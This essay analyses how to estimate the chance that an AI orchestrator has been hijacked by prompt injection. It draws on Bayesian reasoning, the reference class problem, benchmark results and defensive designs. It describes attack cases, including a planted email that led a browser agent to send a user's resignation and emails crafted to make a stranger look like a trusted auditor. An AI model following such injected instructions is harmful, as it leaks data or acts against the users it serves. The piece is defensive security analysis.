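A prior is the probability of compromise that someone assumes before reading a particular instruction. No single prior suits every orchestrator, because risk differs between deployments by a factor of thousands. One number would be convenient, since a developer could build it into a subagent just once, but it would be far too high for some deployments and far too low for others.

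### What averaging does

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of sessions carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the other 1% carry a risk of 5%. In a million sessions, the 990,000 low-risk ones would produce about 10 compromises and the 10,000 high-risk ones 500. The average risk would be about 0.05%, which is about 50 times too high for the low-risk sessions and 100 times too low for the high-risk ones.

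The average is useful for predicting the total number of compromises. A company that runs all million sessions can expect about 510. The typical session's risk would give a worse estimate, since 98% of the compromises happen in the high-risk group. But if the share of high-risk sessions rose from 1% to 2%, the average would almost double, even though neither kind of session had become more dangerous.

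Splitting the sessions into groups avoids the averaging error, but someone has to choose the groups. The same session of the office assistant can be grouped with sessions that run on the same model, sessions that read strangers' email or sessions that can send files. Each group may have a different compromise rate, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) discuss a puzzle about a rodeo that many people entered without paying. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts in the crowd paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only person there who is both. The chance that he didn't pay is 10% if we class him as a Boy Scout and 33% if we class him as a Canadian. No one else is exactly like Alfred, so any usable class has to ignore some of the ways he differs from the others.

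Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects those who define probability as a degree of belief as well as those who define it as a frequency. Many philosophers had thought it affected only the second group. The first group can avoid it only by allowing any belief at all, and then the probabilities give no guidance. Hájek answers that probability is always conditional. On that view, an orchestrator has one probability of compromise given that it reads strangers' email and another given that it runs on a certain model, but no unconditional probability. He concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which condition to use.

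### What a wrong prior does to a judgement

Suppose the office assistant's subagent receives an order to send the contracts folder to an unfamiliar address. A hijacked orchestrator might give such an order one time in ten, and a sound one only one time in 10,000. The order is then 1,000 times likelier to come from a hijacked orchestrator. Bayes' rule combines this ratio with the prior:

odds after the order = odds before × likelihood ratio.

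The probability that the orchestrator is hijacked rises to only about 1% with a prior of 1 in 100,000, but to about 91% with a prior of 1 in 100. The table adds the groups from the averaging example and a milder order, such as sending a price list to a new address, which a hijacked orchestrator is 20 times as likely to give as an uncompromised one.

| Prior | After the mild order (ratio 20) | After the suspicious order (ratio 1,000) |
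|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (low-risk session) | 0.02% | 1% |
| 0.05% (the average) | 1% | 34% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 91% |
| 5% (high-risk session) | 51% | 98% |

The errors matter if they change what the subagent does. Suppose that obeying an attacker does 20 times as much harm as pausing needlessly to ask a person. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a hijack is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. In a low-risk session, a subagent using the averaged prior would pause at the suspicious order, although 99 of every 100 such pauses would be needless. In a high-risk session, it would obey the mild order, although that order more likely than not comes from a hijacked orchestrator.

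Nobody has published likelihood ratios for real orders, and an attacker can lower them by making an order resemble the user's task. If a hijacked orchestrator and an uncompromised one are equally likely to give an order, the ratio is 1 and the order is not evidence either way. The prior therefore matters most against attackers who disguise their orders best. It should never be exactly 0 or 1, because then no evidence could change it.

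### Why the rate keeps changing

Claude Mythos 5 led Gray Swan's benchmark in June 2026, followed by Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 at the start of September, so a prior based on June's best model would have been out of date before the end of the summer.

A model's measured rate can also change while the model stays the same. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8%, and the rate for a single attempt had doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%. By then, Gray Swan's benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and an older model was answering some of the requests. The new attacks are the more likely cause, because when Anthropic checked Fable 5.1's results, attacks succeeded about equally often whichever model answered (1 of 1,653 runs for the older model and 4 of 5,471 for Fable 5.1).

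Developers also change the rate. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that discovered a new class of attacks on Atlas, the company's web browser. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent found a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company expects attackers to keep adapting.

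Attackers also respond to what an agent can reach. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hijack is worth $1,000 to an attacker and that 0.2% of injected emails succeed. Each email is then worth $2 on average. If the company lets the assistant pay invoices and a hijack becomes worth $50,000, each email is worth $100, and attackers have a reason to send many more of them. The compromise rate would rise even though the model and its safeguards had not changed. A low estimate can therefore become wrong if companies give their agents more power because of it.

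SQL injection shows how such a rate can rise and fall over decades. In these attacks, someone types text into a web form and the website's database runs it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C recounts that researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after databases had become central to many websites and few had protected themselves. They are now rare. The post warns that, as companies build AI into most of their software, prompt injection could rise in the same way. It might not then fall, because the fix for SQL injection, which strictly separates commands from data, has no full equivalent inside a language model.

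### Designing as though the orchestrator is compromised

Many security specialists would rather reduce how much the prior matters than estimate it. David C argues that a language model only predicts the next piece of text, so it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train it to respect the difference but can't guarantee that it will. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies, advises developers to use ordinary software rules to limit what models can do, and warns against products whose makers promise to stop prompt injection. OpenAI also thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

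David C recommends giving a model that reads something from an outsider only that outsider's privileges, a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. After the office assistant's orchestrator has read a stranger's email, it could do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't send the contracts folder. A rule that cuts the worst possible loss from $500,000 to $500 reduces the expected loss from such attacks about as much as a thousandfold fall in the compromise rate would, and people can adopt it without knowing the rate.

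Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give another argument for this approach in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which a transfer of information is acceptable if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a company would normally send contracts to its auditor but not to a stranger. An attacker could therefore write an email that contains no command but makes a stranger look like the auditor. A defense that separates instructions from data would not detect this email. They argue that an attacker can always construct a setting in which a forbidden transfer looks legitimate, and that tightening the norms to prevent this will also block legitimate transfers.

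Even if prompt injection can't be prevented in general, we can't infer from that how often agents are compromised. An attack could exist against every agent but be so hard to find that almost nobody succeeds. The impossibility is also disputed. Schneier (2026), a security expert, asserted it in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, but a reader objected that the paper he linked to did not prove it, and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. Schneier also wrote in the post that developers are getting much better at blocking the attacks in specific cases.

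The main difficulty with assuming compromise is that it makes agents less useful. The office assistant's job is to read strangers' requests and send them company documents, so it would be useless if it lost access to the documents whenever it read a request. Strict defences such as CaMeL also made agents fail at more of their ordinary work. Security designers can reply that the company could let the subagent send price lists to any address on the supplier list and require a person's approval for anything else. That would preserve most of the assistant's usefulness. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

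This reply is convincing for rare or irreversible actions but weaker for the hundreds of small actions in a long task, because people who have to approve everything soon stop reading what they approve. Someone must decide which actions to check, which still requires at least a rough idea of how often orders come from an attacker.

### Treating safeguarded models as near zero

Recent test results have encouraged a more optimistic view. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's Claude Code, describing Opus 5 as "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder suggested that the browser problem may be solved, based on the zero result. That result applied only with auto mode on, but Anthropic has since made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

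Most sessions probably contain no attack, and this view is right for them. A subagent that treated every order with suspicion would waste a lot of work.

But even a low success rate per attack can lead to many compromises when attackers act at scale. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker sending one malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If an agent read every inbox and 1% of the attacks worked, ten agents would be compromised on average. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, its safeguards had cut the success rate of an internal browser attacker from 8.0% to 1.4%. The company still called a 1% rate a "meaningful risk" and said that no browser agent is immune. In the card for Opus 5, it also warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Its own stronger coding attacker later succeeded against that model in nine out of ten attempts.

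Anthropic responds to results like that last one by saying that real attackers lack its testers' advantages, but attackers may not need all of them. The attacks that CAISI and its British partners wrote for AgentDojo's simulated workplace also worked in its travel, messaging and banking environments. However, that test used a model from 2024, and nobody has shown that attacks transfer as easily between deployments of current models.

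The more serious problem is that "current models" covers very different systems. On the September version of Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Some models have no published figure. In a comparison of developers' safety documents from mid-2026, VentureBeat found injection tests on four surfaces for Claude Opus 4.8, one for GPT-5.5 and none for Google's Gemini 3 models, though OpenAI has published much more since then. A prior near zero is reasonable for a recently tested model with its safeguards on and little exposure to attackers, but it is a poor default when nothing is known about the orchestrator.

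### Estimating by class of deployment

A third approach is to estimate the rate separately for each kind of deployment. CAISI comes closest to recommending this, although it wrote about attackers' goals rather than deployments. It advises evaluators to look at each malicious task separately as well as at the average. In its tests, getting an agent to run a hostile program was easy and very damaging. Stealing a user's largest files had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against ignoring it for that reason alone.

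For an orchestrator, an estimator could ask five questions:

1. What has the orchestrator read? This includes its subagents' reports, its stored memory and the descriptions of its tools, as well as emails and web pages.
2. Who could have written it? A file that only employees can edit belongs in a different class from an inbox that anyone can write to, especially if the writers stand to gain from influencing an AI system.
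3. What can it reach? Access to money or secrets attracts attackers and makes a success more harmful. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, and to give it specific tasks instead of telling it to take "whatever action is needed".
4. Which model and safeguards does it run? The best evidence is a recent test of the same model on the same surface with the same safeguards. If a weaker model reads the untrusted content, its results matter more.
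5. How far does the instruction depart from the task? An order to send contracts is much more suspicious when the user asked for price lists.

The answers to the first four questions determine the prior. The fifth question is about the particular instruction, so its answer belongs in the likelihood ratio. An estimator who also raised the prior because the instruction looked odd would count the same evidence twice.

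The result should be a range. Suppose the office assistant's orchestrator reads 30 emails from outsiders in a session. There is no count of injections in private email, so the rates for web pages (1 in 124,000) and CVs (at most 1 in 1,000) can serve as rough low and high values. Suppose also that between 0.2% and 5% of injections work, with the higher figure allowing for attacks that fit the task better than those in a benchmark. Multiplying these together gives a chance of compromise per session of about 1 in 2 million with the low values and about 1 in 670 with the high values.

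The two ends of the range differ about 3,000-fold, but the range is still useful for some decisions. After the mild order, with a ratio of 20, the probability of a hijack would be between 0.001% and 3%. Pausing becomes worthwhile at 4.8%, so the subagent can go ahead. After the suspicious order, with a ratio of 1,000, the probability would be between 0.05% and 60%, which falls on both sides of that threshold. The subagent should ask in this case, because a needless pause does far less harm than obeying an attacker. A single figure from the middle of the range would have hidden this uncertainty.

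Critics can object that this only moves the reference class problem into the choice of questions. Two careful people could sort the same sessions differently and get different estimates, and someone who wanted a low number could look for a class that produced one. Adding more detail doesn't solve this, because a class defined by the exact model, safeguards, inbox and permissions may describe the office assistant perfectly but contain too few sessions to estimate a rate.

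Roth and Tolbert partly answer this by arguing that the problem becomes easier when people make many predictions instead of one. Suppose one estimator sorts sessions by model and another by who can write to the inbox. For a certain group of 50,000 sessions, the first predicts a rate of 1 in 10,000, or five compromises, and the second predicts 1 in 100, or 500. Counting the compromises in that group would show that at least one of them is wrong, and an estimator whose scheme was faulty could then correct it and look for the next large disagreement. Two schemes that have both passed such checks can't differ much over a large share of sessions, though Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that they can still differ about a single one.

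The method depends on knowing what happened in each session, so a company that doesn't know what share of hijacks it detects can't rely on it. Measuring very low rates also takes a great many sessions. In 100,000 sessions, we would expect one compromise at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and 0.1 at a rate of 1 in a million, so finding none would hardly distinguish the two rates. The method is therefore better for finding a class whose risk has been seriously underestimated than for measuring how safe the safest class is.

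### What a subagent can see

A subagent judging an order usually can't answer most of the five questions. It receives the order without the emails that prompted it, and it may not know which other tools the orchestrator has. It may not even know which model is giving the orders, because requests can fall back to a different model. In the September run of Gray Swan's benchmark, requests to Fable 5.1 fell back to an older model in 23% of runs. The subagent can judge how unusual the order looks, but often only against earlier orders, because it hasn't seen the user's original request.

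Asking the orchestrator for the missing facts would not help much, since a hijacked orchestrator could lie. The subagent might also be too willing to believe the lie. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify.

The operator is better placed to estimate the prior because it chose the models, safeguards and permissions, and its software can record what the orchestrator reads. That software could attach to each order a short label that the orchestrator can't edit, listing the outside sources the orchestrator had read in the session and who could write to them. The label could also include recent failed or blocked tool calls, which David C recommends monitoring because attackers often need several tries to refine an attack. With this label, a subagent could start from a low prior when the orchestrator is working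 in a private repository and a higher one after it has read a stranger's email. Without the label, the subagent has only the range its operator set in advance, and should use the upper end for any action it can't undo.
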